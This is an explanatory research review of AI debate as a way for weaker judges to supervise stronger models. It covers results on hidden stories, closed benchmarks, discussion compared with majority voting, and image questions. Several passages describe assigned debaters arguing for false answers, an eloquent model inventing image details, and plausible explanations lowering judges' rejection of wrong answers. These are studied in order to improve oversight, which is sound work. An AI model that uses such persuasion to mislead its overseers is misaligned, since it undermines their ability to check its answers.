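Suppose debate corrects 60% of the judge's wrong answers (the repair rate) and reverses 5% of its right ones (the harm rate). A judge that starts at 48% accuracy gains 0.52 × 0.60 − 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.288, or about 29 points, which takes it to 77%, close to the result that Khan and colleagues observed. The accuracy of a judge that starts at 92.5% changes by 0.075 × 0.60 − 0.925 × 0.05 = −0.001, or almost nothing, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that debate could reverse.

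In practice, both rates would change if the judge could read the story. The judge could check a misleading quotation in context, which should lower the harm rate. The mistakes that remain after reading are likely to be the hard ones, which should lower the repair rate too. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues measured these rates for a judge with the text, because each of their judges read either the source or a debate, but not both.

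Debate has a smaller advantage on QuALITY when the judge can see the passage, and Elasky and colleagues infer from this that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence and not from better checking of answers. The inference is plausible, but the smaller advantage is poor evidence for it by itself, since a higher baseline would shrink the gain whatever its source. The experiment with quotations alone supports the inference more directly.

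### The same science questions with and without an explanation

A better test of what hidden evidence contributes would keep the judge's baseline fixed and change only what the debaters can read. The two versions of GPQA that Kenton and colleagues used come closest. The judge sees only the question and two answers in both versions, so its accuracy without debate should be the same apart from chance. The debaters can quote from the expert's explanation in the extractive version but not in the closed one, with the same check on quotations. Any real difference in the judge's accuracy after debate must come from giving the debaters the explanation.

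Kenton and colleagues plot accuracy for each version, but they test for significance only on whole groups of tasks. Debate clearly helped most judges on the extractive tasks as a group, but it helped little or not at all on closed questions. This is what we would expect if hidden evidence mattered, but the groups also differ in subject and difficulty. The two GPQA versions avoid that problem, but each has only 128 questions. At accuracies near 60%, two independent debate scores would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

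Even if the difference were large, its cause would be unclear, because the explanation changes several things at once. It gives the debaters evidence to pass on to the judge and teaches them the science. When Khan and colleagues tried debate on GPQA without explanations, they had the impression that the debaters knew too little to argue persuasively. An expert's explanation also gives the honest debater far more to quote, because it sets out why one answer is correct, whereas a QuALITY story usually contains passages that seem to support either answer. A judge who had learned to trust verified quotations could then pick the right answer without understanding any of the chemistry.

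Experimenters could separate some of these effects by letting the debaters read the explanation but not quote it. If the judge still did better than in the closed version, checked quotations could not be the reason.

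## Results on text questions the judge can read in full

A closed question has no source text, so the judge can read everything the debaters can. Debate can then help only through what the debaters know or can work out. Much of the evidence comes from two sets of experiments published in 2024, a large one by Kenton and colleagues and a more exploratory one by Khan and colleagues.

### Four judges on five benchmarks

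Kenton and colleagues used five closed benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA, the PrOntoQA logic puzzles and GSM8KQA, which they built from grade-school maths problems. For GSM8KQA, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short programs for each problem, then gave the judge a choice between one that produced the right answer and one that did not. They drew 128 questions from each benchmark, 640 in all.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters for three rounds. It wrote four drafts of each speech, and another call to the same model picked the most persuasive one. One debate took 24 drafts and six selections, while direct answering took a single short reply from the judge. The judges were the same four as on the extractive tasks, ranging from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

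| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The p-values come from a permutation test that compares debate with direct answering question by question. If debate makes no difference, the two labels are interchangeable on every question. Kenton and colleagues randomly swapped the labels 10,000 times and counted how often the gap was at least as large as the real one. For GPT-3.5 this happened 3.7% of the time, which is below their 5% threshold for significance.

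The GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence for a gain. With four judges and a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one result is significant by luck is about 19% if the tests are independent. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and the GPT-3.5 result does not meet the corrected threshold of 1.25%.

The result for Gemini 1.0 Pro does not prove that debate had no effect either. If the judge was right under one protocol and wrong under the other on a fifth of the 640 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about ±3.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a true gain of two or three points.

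Kenton and colleagues give little weight to the results from their weakest and strongest judges. They suspect that Gemma 7B is too weak to learn much from a debate. This fits the fact that it didn't gain even when the debaters had an article it could not see. Gemini 1.5 Pro is as capable as the debaters, so its result is weak evidence about supervising a stronger model. From the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, they conclude that debate has a small benefit or none. Debate beat consultancy on closed questions, but consultancy is the weaker baseline.

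The loss for Gemini 1.5 Pro is easier to understand given its accuracy without debate. Answering directly, it chose the right option on 84% of the closed questions. With b again standing for the judge's accuracy alone, debate raises accuracy only if

repair rate / harm rate > b / (1 − b).

At 84% accuracy, the judge has 5.25 right answers for every wrong one (0.84/0.16). If debate turned 4% of this judge's right answers wrong, it would have to correct 21% of the wrong ones to break even. For a judge that scores 65% alone, the ratio is only about 1.9. An equally capable debater is also unlikely to correct many of the judge's mistakes, because it tends to make the same ones.

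### MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA separately

Pooling the five benchmarks could hide real effects. MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA depend heavily on knowledge, while the other two test arithmetic and logic and make up 256 of the 640 questions. If debate added six points on each of the three knowledge benchmarks and took away nine on each of the other two, the average change would be zero.

Kenton and colleagues show each benchmark's results only in charts with error bars, and they test for significance only on the pooled tasks. With 128 questions and the same assumption as before, the margin of error on a single benchmark is almost eight points either way, so even a five-point gain on MMLU would be hard to tell from chance.

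Khan and colleagues first tried debate as a way for a model to improve its own answers, with GPT-4 arguing both sides and judging. On nine of ten benchmarks, all except TruthfulQA, this gave lower accuracy than GPT-4 answering without a debate. They describe these results in an appendix that explains why they chose to study stories hidden from the judge instead.

Their baseline was demanding because, for each benchmark, they used the highest-scoring of four ways of prompting a single model: asking the question directly, showing five solved examples first, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and asking for a plan before the solution. Picking the highest of four noisy scores exaggerates how good the method is. If all four were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of two points, the highest would be about two points too high on average. This could explain why debate lost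 narrowly on one benchmark, but it is less likely to explain why it lost on nine.

Judging debates between copies of itself did not improve GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU. Khan and colleagues also had Claude 2, a less capable model, judge debates between copies of GPT-4, and it did no better than when it answered the questions alone. This second result is more relevant to supervision because the debaters were stronger than the judge. Khan and colleagues guessed that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments. They give no accuracy figures for this test, so it is unclear how large a gain the test could have failed to detect.

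The gain on TruthfulQA is plausible because the judge may know the correct fact but still repeat the common misconception, and an opponent who points out the mistake could remind it of the fact. But this is one success in ten attempts with equally capable models. Kenton and colleagues also found that half of the 12 TruthfulQA mistakes they examined involved ambiguous questions, where the benchmark's answer may be disputable.

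**GPQA.** GPT-4 scored above 70% without help on all ten of the original benchmarks, so Khan and colleagues wondered whether debate needed harder questions. They tried GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored below 40% even with solved examples and step-by-step reasoning. Their impression was that the debaters knew too little to argue persuasively, and a rough calculation supports this. A model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. A score of 40% implies k = 20%, so GPT-4 was probably guessing on at least four questions in five. The judge can learn little from a debate between two such models.

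Debate therefore failed to help for different reasons on MMLU and GPQA. The judge could already answer many of the MMLU questions that the debaters could, while the GPQA questions were too hard for both. Debate needs questions that the debaters can answer and the judge cannot, but on which the judge can still recognise the better argument.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 date from 2023 and have also been superseded. The GPQA result is the most likely to be out of date, because it depended on how little the debaters knew. Khan and colleagues recommended repeating the test with a weaker judge once better models were available, especially on GPQA. Later experiments with newer models have again given mixed results. Elasky and colleagues found gains for some weak judges on code and logic, but the weaker AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested did not correct their mistakes.

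### Changing the set-up

A small or absent gain could be the result of a poor set-up, so Kenton and colleagues varied theirs.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. This result is more informative for closed questions than for hidden stories, where an opening speech can supply the decisive passage. On a closed question, a second debater can contribute mainly by exposing errors in the first debater's reasoning, which isn't possible until round two.

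Kenton and colleagues also used the first draft of each speech instead of the most persuasive of four, and accuracy did not fall substantially. Selecting among drafts is an easy substitute for training debaters to win, since both favour persuasive speeches. The researchers therefore count this result as a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. They say the same of their result on the number of rounds, but add that trained debaters might learn to make better use of extra rounds.

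The judges may also not have known how to judge a debate. Developers train and test their models mostly on answering questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this gives direct answering an advantage. They put six solved examples in the judges' prompt, but this brought no significant improvement. With the longer prompts, Gemma 7B often failed to give a valid answer to the GSM8KQA debates. But six examples are a much weaker remedy than training, and Kenton and colleagues still think that training judges on debates might lift them above the direct-answer baseline.

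Letting Bob read Alice's speech before writing his own gave him the last word but made no significant difference. Running each debate a second time with the answers in the opposite order also made no significant difference. The judges often favoured one position, more so in debate than in direct answering, but randomising the order was enough to keep this from distorting the average. Having the judge reason step by step before answering usually made no difference or lowered accuracy.

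### Do stronger debaters help?

If arguments matter on closed questions, better debaters should make the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a tournament between Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of which selected its speeches from four drafts. The debaters gave only opening speeches, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged.

Kenton and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected share of wins for debater 1 is

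1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/500)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 61% of debates. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On closed questions, the ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less with them.

Debate may have added little partly because the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was at least as capable as every contestant and so gained little from their arguments. But the results were broadly similar when Kenton and colleagues repeated the tournament with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge.

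They also gave each model one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Every model did better on the right side, especially on closed questions. But on those questions the right side would have an advantage even if the judge ignored the debate, so the result isn't clear support for the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A judge that is right 84% of the time on its own and ignores the speeches would let the right side win 84% of debates, which is a lead of about 360 points by the formula above. With a hidden story, the judge starts at about 50%, so an advantage for the right side must come from the transcript.

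A better test would be whether debate's advantage grows as the debaters improve. Khan and colleagues found that it did on stories hidden from the judge, but Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend on closed questions.

### Letting a debater choose its answer

Assigning sides is artificial, because a model in ordinary use gives the answer it prefers. Kenton and colleagues therefore reanalysed their transcripts to simulate open consultancy and open debate. For open consultancy, they kept only the transcripts in which the consultant defended the answer it had given when asked directly. For open debate, they treated the debater defending that answer as the one who had chosen its side.

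An open consultant, which chooses the answer it argues for, is a much more useful adviser than one assigned an answer. As the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 84% of the closed questions, so a judge that always agreed with it would score 84%. The weaker judges did better with an open consultant than with an open debate, and the strongest judge did about equally well with both.

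Judges made different mistakes under the two protocols. They usually agreed with an open consultant, whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they agreed somewhat less often when the chosen answer was right, but rejected it much more often when it was wrong. As an illustration, suppose 84% of the chosen answers are right. A judge that agrees with the consultant 95% of the time regardless has an accuracy of 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.05, or about 81%, and catches only 5% of the errors. If in debate it agrees with 85% of the right choices and 50% of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.50, or about 79%, but it catches half the errors.

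In this example, the consultant is slightly better for someone who only wants answers, but the judge in the consultancy is almost useless for training the stronger model because it rewards nearly every mistake the model makes. Debate could therefore be valuable for training even where it does not raise the judge's average accuracy. However, a judge that answers directly and ignores the stronger model also rejects many of its mistakes, so a developer would want to know whether debate catches more of them than this baseline does.

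### Do debaters argue too badly for false answers?

If honesty training makes a debater worse at arguing for the false side, one could object that the experiments so far have not tested real debates, because one side argued weakly.

Khan and colleagues' debaters found it very hard to write a persuasive case for a wrong answer on MMLU and similar benchmarks. They often conceded or pointed out the error they had introduced to reach the assigned answer. Changing the prompts did not fix this, and small changes could make it worse. When Khan and colleagues reworded part of their consultant's prompt, concessions affected a further 3% of the questions.

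Kenton and colleagues told their models that not conceding was important, and found the arguments they read coherent. But coherent arguments for false answers can still be weak. In one consultancy on a TruthfulQA question, the consultant had to defend the false answer that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked which program had won and against whom. The consultant eventually named a program, Handtalk, but never a player, and suggested that the records might be hard to find. The judge chose the correct answer, 2016.

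The objection is correct about the debaters, but it does not explain the missing gains. If the wrong side concedes or argues badly, the judge's task becomes easier and its accuracy should rise. Suppose the wrong side concedes in a share c of debates, the judge then always picks the right answer, and its accuracy in the remaining debates is a. Its overall accuracy is

c + (1 − c) × a.

Suppose a judge scores 80% both alone and after debates, and a debater concedes in 10% of the debates. The judge's accuracy in the remaining, genuine debates is then a = (0.80 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 78%. If the questions with concessions were no easier than the others, the genuine debates lowered the judge's accuracy by about two points, and the concessions offset the loss. The lack of any gain on MMLU could therefore mean that genuine debates made the judge less accurate.

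The size of this effect depends on which questions debaters concede. Concessions are probably most common on easy questions, where the false answer is obviously false and the judge would have been right anyway. If the judge alone scores 95% on those questions, concessions in 10% of the debates add only half a point. A debater may also concede when it has the right answer, because it mistakenly believes the other one. Khan and colleagues observed that debaters on the wrong side conceded much more often, so concessions should still raise accuracy overall. They do not report how many of their MMLU debates contained a concession.

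For the same reason, the one positive result for a weaker judge, the gain for GPT-3.5, may partly reflect debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro conceded or barely argued back. Kenton and colleagues also drew the wrong option at random, which makes the false side harder to defend.

Khan and colleagues point out that if the wrong side always conceded, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the protocol would be useless on questions the model did not know the answer to. They think models trained only to be helpful, and not to be honest, would make better debaters on these benchmarks. Such models would remove the easy decisions the judge gets when the wrong side concedes, but they might also give the honest side more to refute, so it is uncertain whether accuracy would fall.

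### Discussion between equals and majority voting

Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged its own copies, and so did GPT-4 on nine of ten benchmarks. A separate line of research also uses equally capable models, but without a judge or assigned sides. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, but it is called discussion here to distinguish it from debate before a judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced an influential version in which several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise their own answers until they agree. This raised accuracy on a set of reasoning and factual tasks.

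The baseline in that work was a single model, but several models can beat one without any discussion. If each answer is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of nine answers to a yes/no question is right about 73% of the time. Measuring what discussion adds therefore requires comparing it with a vote among the same number of answers.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, the maths benchmark behind GSM8KQA. Three copies of the model answered each question and then discussed it for two rounds, producing nine responses per question. A single response was right 76.7% of the time.

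| Responses | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Discussion beat a single answer by more than six points, but three copies voting without discussion achieved most of that gain. The remaining six responses added almost six points when used as more votes and half a point when used for discussion. Huang and colleagues conclude that discussion helps mainly by combining several answers, not by getting the models to correct one another.

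*Debate or Vote* extends the comparison to seven benchmarks, with five copies of a small model and several forms of discussion. The table gives average accuracy, using whichever form of discussion did best for each model.

| Model | One answer | Best discussion | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting won even though the best form of discussion was chosen after the results were known, which favours discussion. Much of the gap for Qwen came from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and no form of discussion scored above 84%. On the professional medicine questions from MMLU, discussion was one or two points ahead of voting with Qwen, but with Llama even the best form of discussion was about two points behind. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best form of discussion were nearly level on the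 two benchmarks tested.

### Why discussion may not move beliefs towards the truth

*Debate or Vote* explains these results with its theorem that discussion among equally confident models leaves their expected beliefs unchanged. The proof represents a model's belief by a weight on each possible answer. If the weights are 6 for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one, the model's belief in the correct answer is 6/10, which is also the probability that it gives that answer when asked.

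The model now reads five answers, one of them its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. If all five copies hold the same belief, three of the five answers will be correct on average, so the expected new belief is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 9/15, which is again 0.6. A single round can raise the belief to 11/15 (0.73) if all five answers are correct, or lower it to 7/15 (0.47) if only one is, but these changes cancel on average.

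The general proof has the same form. Let S be the total weight, p the belief in the correct answer and n the number of answers read. The correct answer starts with weight pS and gains np on average, so the expected new belief is (pS + np)/(S + n) = p. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In the experiments, the individual models' average accuracy did stay roughly level from round to round.

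A vote can still be more accurate than the individual voters, because when each voter is slightly more likely to choose the correct answer than any other, that answer is likely to win. In this account, the gain comes from voting, while discussion changes beliefs without making them more accurate on average.

The proof depends on the strong assumption that models count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. Debate is supposed to help because a reader can tell a good argument from a bad one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this ability to the mathematics. After reading the others' reasoning, a model distributes some extra weight according to its own assessment. If, in the example, it adds 5 units and gives 4 of them to the correct answer, the expected belief becomes (6 + 3 + 4)/(10 + 5 + 5) = 13/20, or 0.65. If it had divided the units in proportion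 to its existing belief, with 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, the belief would have stayed at 0.6.

The theorem therefore allows discussion to help, but only if models assess arguments better than their prior beliefs alone would allow. If they assess arguments worse, discussion harms them. Liu and colleagues trained small models to choose between conflicting solutions the models had written, and this improved their later discussions. They also prove that the benefit shrinks with each round. The accumulated weights become harder to shift, and the models' answers grow more alike, which makes a final vote less informative. If the correlation between the answers of five models is 0.5, their votes are only as informative as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent votes.

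### When discussion lowers accuracy

If models assess arguments badly, their votes should be less accurate after discussion than before it. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found this pattern on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, some with copies of one model and some mixed. Each group voted before and after two rounds of discussion. Accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points.

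Several of these drops are small enough to be due to chance, since each test used 100 questions repeated over five random samples. The agreement across all ten groups is less likely to be due to chance, although the groups share models and so are not independent. Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. On MMLU, discussion raised accuracy in three groups and lowered it in seven. The largest drop was 12 points, in the group with one Llama and two copies of Mistral. On GSM8K, discussion raised accuracy in six groups and lowered it in four.

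When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the models to maximise a reward for correct answers, but this did not clearly reduce the changes from right to wrong.

*Debate or Vote* gives an idea of how much these changes lower accuracy. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used the answer key to freeze a model's answer as soon as it was right. On formal logic questions from MMLU, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Nobody could do this without knowing the answers, but the result suggests that the discussions produced correct answers that the models then gave up.

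Most of these experiments used small or old models, and newer reasoning models may change their answers less often. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested ten copies of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. The copies changed their answers only 2% to 6% of the time, compared with 42% to 90% for models of similar size without this mode. Discussion improved the group's accuracy in one test, but the share of questions that at least one copy answered correctly fell from 93% to 91%. When the copies instead reviewed their own work separately, that share rose to 94%. On a set of hard maths problems, discussion used about 22,300 tokens per question, compared with 12,500 for separate review and 1,800 for a single answer.

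*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion did slightly better than voting on average in open-weight models, with gains on some questions largely cancelled by losses on others. If the questions that benefit could be predicted, discussion could be used only on those, so the experimenters tried to predict them from three initial votes. The votes helped identify questions on which discussion would do no harm, but not those on which it would help.

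## Results on questions about images

A judge that reasons well can still get a question about an image wrong because it misread the image. A debater that read the image correctly could in principle correct the mistake. There is little evidence on whether this happens, because in most debates about images the judge could not see the image.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on 128 questions from MMMU, a college-level benchmark with images, and showed the image to the debaters, the consultant and the judge. Debate did not differ significantly from direct answering (p = 0.11). They report in the main text that consultancy was significantly worse than both, but they note in an appendix that the p-value for debate against consultancy was low on the other types of task but not on images.

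Of the four judges Kenton and colleagues used, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so it judged debates between copies of itself. It had the same inputs and ability as the debaters, and either fact could explain why debate made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues could compare this judge with weaker ones on closed text questions, but not on questions about images.

When asked directly, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right option on 71% of the image questions, compared with 84% of the closed text questions. Debate could therefore have added up to 29 points, so a high baseline does not explain why it added little. If the model guessed between the two options whenever it did not know the answer, it knew the answer to 42% of the image questions (solving k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.71, where k is the share it knew). The debaters were probably guessing on much the same questions as the judge, and so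 had little to tell it.

The test was also too small to rule out a useful gain or a serious loss. If debate and direct answering led to different picks on a fifth of the questions, a p-value of 0.11 would correspond to a gap of about six points.

In open debate, one debater defends the answer it gives when asked directly. On images the judge was the same model, so this was also the answer the judge would have given alone, apart from random variation. Debate therefore in effect corrected one of the judge's own errors each time the judge rejected a wrong choice, and introduced an error each time the judge rejected a right one. With direct answers 71% accurate, debate breaks even when the share of wrong choices the judge rejects is about 2.4 times the share of right choices it rejects (0.71/0.29). Overall accuracy on images was about the same in open debate as in open consultancy.

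Experimenters could separate the two explanations by showing everyone the image and using a weaker vision model as the judge. None of the experiments described below did this.

### Judges that see little or nothing of the image

Debate has produced large gains when the judge could not see the whole image. In the earliest experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from four or six random lit pixels, then used it as the judge. Two debaters saw the whole digit. Each started by naming a digit, and one of them named the correct one. They then took turns revealing one lit pixel each, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

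| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate | Debate in which the liar need not commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Much of the improvement depends on making the liar commit to a digit in advance, because the honest debater can then choose pixels that rule out that digit. The improvement does not come from cutting ten options to two, because Irving and colleagues let the liar try all nine false digits in separate games and counted the image as a win for the liar if any digit succeeded.

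The debaters chose which pixels to show the judge, much as debaters choose quotations from a story the judge cannot see, but they could not lie about a pixel. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could show only lit pixels, so an honest debater defending a 5 could not show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The debaters were also search programs that tried thousands of continuations against the judge itself before each move, so their play was far closer to perfect than that of language models.

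Irving and colleagues say the experiment replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". Networks of this kind read complete digits almost perfectly, so a judge that saw the whole image would have made almost no errors for debate to correct.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people could debate whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the picture, but each could reveal only one pixel. In their example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the photograph shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but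 they played it only informally and report no accuracy figures.

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested debate on three benchmarks: MMMU, MME (yes/no questions) and MathVista (mathematical questions). The debaters were four vision models with about 7 billion parameters each, and the judge was a text-only model with 32 billion. Debaters defended their own answers, so they debated only when two of them disagreed. Those two each wrote a description of the image and argued for two rounds. The judge then read the question, both descriptions and the transcript. In consultancy, one of the models also defended its own answer.

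| Vision model | Its own accuracy on disputed questions | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The baseline here is the debaters' accuracy, whereas in the experiments on weak judges it is the accuracy of the judge alone. The largest gain, almost 29 points for Molmo-7B-O, mainly reflects how often that model was wrong when another disagreed with it. A judge could have gained a good deal by always siding with Molmo's opponent. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four, are more informative. A judge that always accepted its answer would have been right on 55.0% of its disputed questions, and debate raised this to 60.5%.

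Even those 5.5 points may not all come from the arguments. The judge had more than four times as many parameters as any debater and had been trained on the outputs of a strong reasoning model, so it may have reasoned better than the debaters about college-level questions. Giving the judge the question and the two descriptions without a debate could test this.

None of these judges saw an image, and the prompt told them so. The result therefore belongs with those on hidden stories, but while software can check that a quotation occurs in a story, nothing checked the descriptions against the image. The judge could only test whether a debater's claims agreed with each other and with that debater's description. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead the judge by describing things that are not in the image.

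The verdicts were still useful for training. Adhikari and Lapata trained LLaVA-OneVision on the judge's reasoning from debates, and its average accuracy on benchmarks left out of its training rose from 63.2% to 67.5%. Training on reasoning from consultancies instead raised it to 65.0%.

### Why words may not correct a misreading

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 50 in 2019 and 45 in 2020, and the question is whether sales rose or fell. A judge that reads both bars correctly but confuses the order of the years has made a mistake in inference. A debater can set out the two figures in order, and the judge can follow the correction from the words alone.

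Another judge misreads the first bar as 40 instead of 50 and concludes that sales rose. If Alice says the bar reaches 50 and Bob says 40, their statements don't help the judge decide who is right, because each would have defended its assigned side whatever the chart showed. The judge has to look at the chart again, and if it still sees 40, it will wrongly side with Bob.

Words can still sometimes help the judge see what is in an image. A debater can point to a part the judge had overlooked, or replace a hard visual question with an easier one, such as whether the 2019 bar is taller than its neighbour. Alice did something similar when she asked what surrounded the supposed blade of grass. But this only works if the judge can see the smaller detail correctly, so letting a debater crop and enlarge part of the image might help more than another round of argument.

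Recent benchmarks suggest that models often misread images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text and symbols.

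This is only indirect evidence against debate. A judge that reasons for longer has only its own reading of the image, while a debater may have a better one. But the judge still has to decide which debater's reading to believe, and its own reading is unreliable on the questions where it needs help.

The share of perceptual errors makes a large difference to what debate can achieve. Let s be that share, and let r_p and r_i be the repair rates for mistakes in perception and in everything else. The overall repair rate is

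s × r_p + (1 − s) × r_i.

Suppose debate corrects 10% of misreadings and 60% of other mistakes. With s = 0.73, the overall repair rate is 0.073 + 0.162, or about 24%. For a judge that starts at 71% accuracy, with a harm rate of 5%, debate would add about 3 percentage points. If it corrected 60% of all mistakes, it would add about 14. Misreadings probably make up a smaller share of mistakes on MMMU than Kelly and colleagues found, because its questions also require college-level knowledge.

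*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 errors that 24 models made on a different set of visual tasks. Of these, 53% were errors of perception and only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning. A further 41% concerned things the image did not show directly, such as what lay behind an obstacle or what had happened earlier. Arguments seem more likely to help with this last group, since the judge may see everything relevant and still fail to draw the conclusion.

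A debater can correct the judge's misreading of an image only if it doesn't make the same mistake. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found that, on tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses across models. A debater may therefore share the judge's weaknesses even if the two models come from different companies.

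The results of Kelly and colleagues are more encouraging for debate. Their five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries, but were right on every try and every close variant of a question only 86% of the time on average. Many of their errors were therefore ones the same model could avoid on another attempt. A debater might correct such an error by prompting the judge to look again, but asking the judge the same question several times and taking the majority answer might also correct it. Any test of debate on images would need this second method as a baseline.

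### How judges use an image they can see

Developers already use models that read images to grade other models' answers. Two studies from October 2026 examined how these judges combine the image with the text. Neither study ran debates, but both are relevant to how a judge would use a debater's argument.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 judges an image, a question and one proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then repeated the test with a short explanation supporting the answer.

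| | No explanation | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

On average, explanations made judges more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3%, because the extra right answers they accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same average effect as ordinary ones. Generic text unrelated to the question did not have this effect, so the judges were responding to the content of the explanations.

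Cai and colleagues analysed the change with signal detection theory, which distinguishes a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general willingness to accept them. Let W be the rate at which a judge rejects wrong answers, R the rate at which it rejects right ones, and z the function that converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. The ability to discriminate is

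d′ = z(W) − z(R),

and the bar an answer must clear for acceptance is

c = ½[z(W) + z(R)].

Applying these formulas to the averages in the table gives a small rise in d′, from 0.54 to 0.61, and a large fall in c, from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues computed both for each judge and found that the bar (c) fell significantly on average, but they found no clear change in discrimination (d′).

In a debate, both answers come with an argument. If each argument makes the judge more willing to accept its answer by the same amount, the effects cancel when the judge compares the two, and its accuracy depends on d′. In the standard model, the judge picks the right answer over a wrong one with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the values above, this is 65% without explanations and 67% with them. This calculation is rough because it averages over very different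 judges and ignores replies between debaters, but it suggests why debate might leave the accuracy of a judge that sees the image almost unchanged, as on MMMU, while consultancy, where only one answer is argued for, lowers it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions. Both rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation to read, and Luna also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a second dataset, however, Luna accepted wrong answers more often when it had an explanation.

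The effect also appeared on questions that the judges could answer themselves. On one set, they were right 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. Judges told to work out their own answer first rejected more wrong answers on average, though results varied from judge to judge. Experimenters could similarly have a debate judge answer the question before it reads the arguments.

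The judges used the image. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with a blank one for 11 judges under four conditions, with and without explanations, discrimination fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition.

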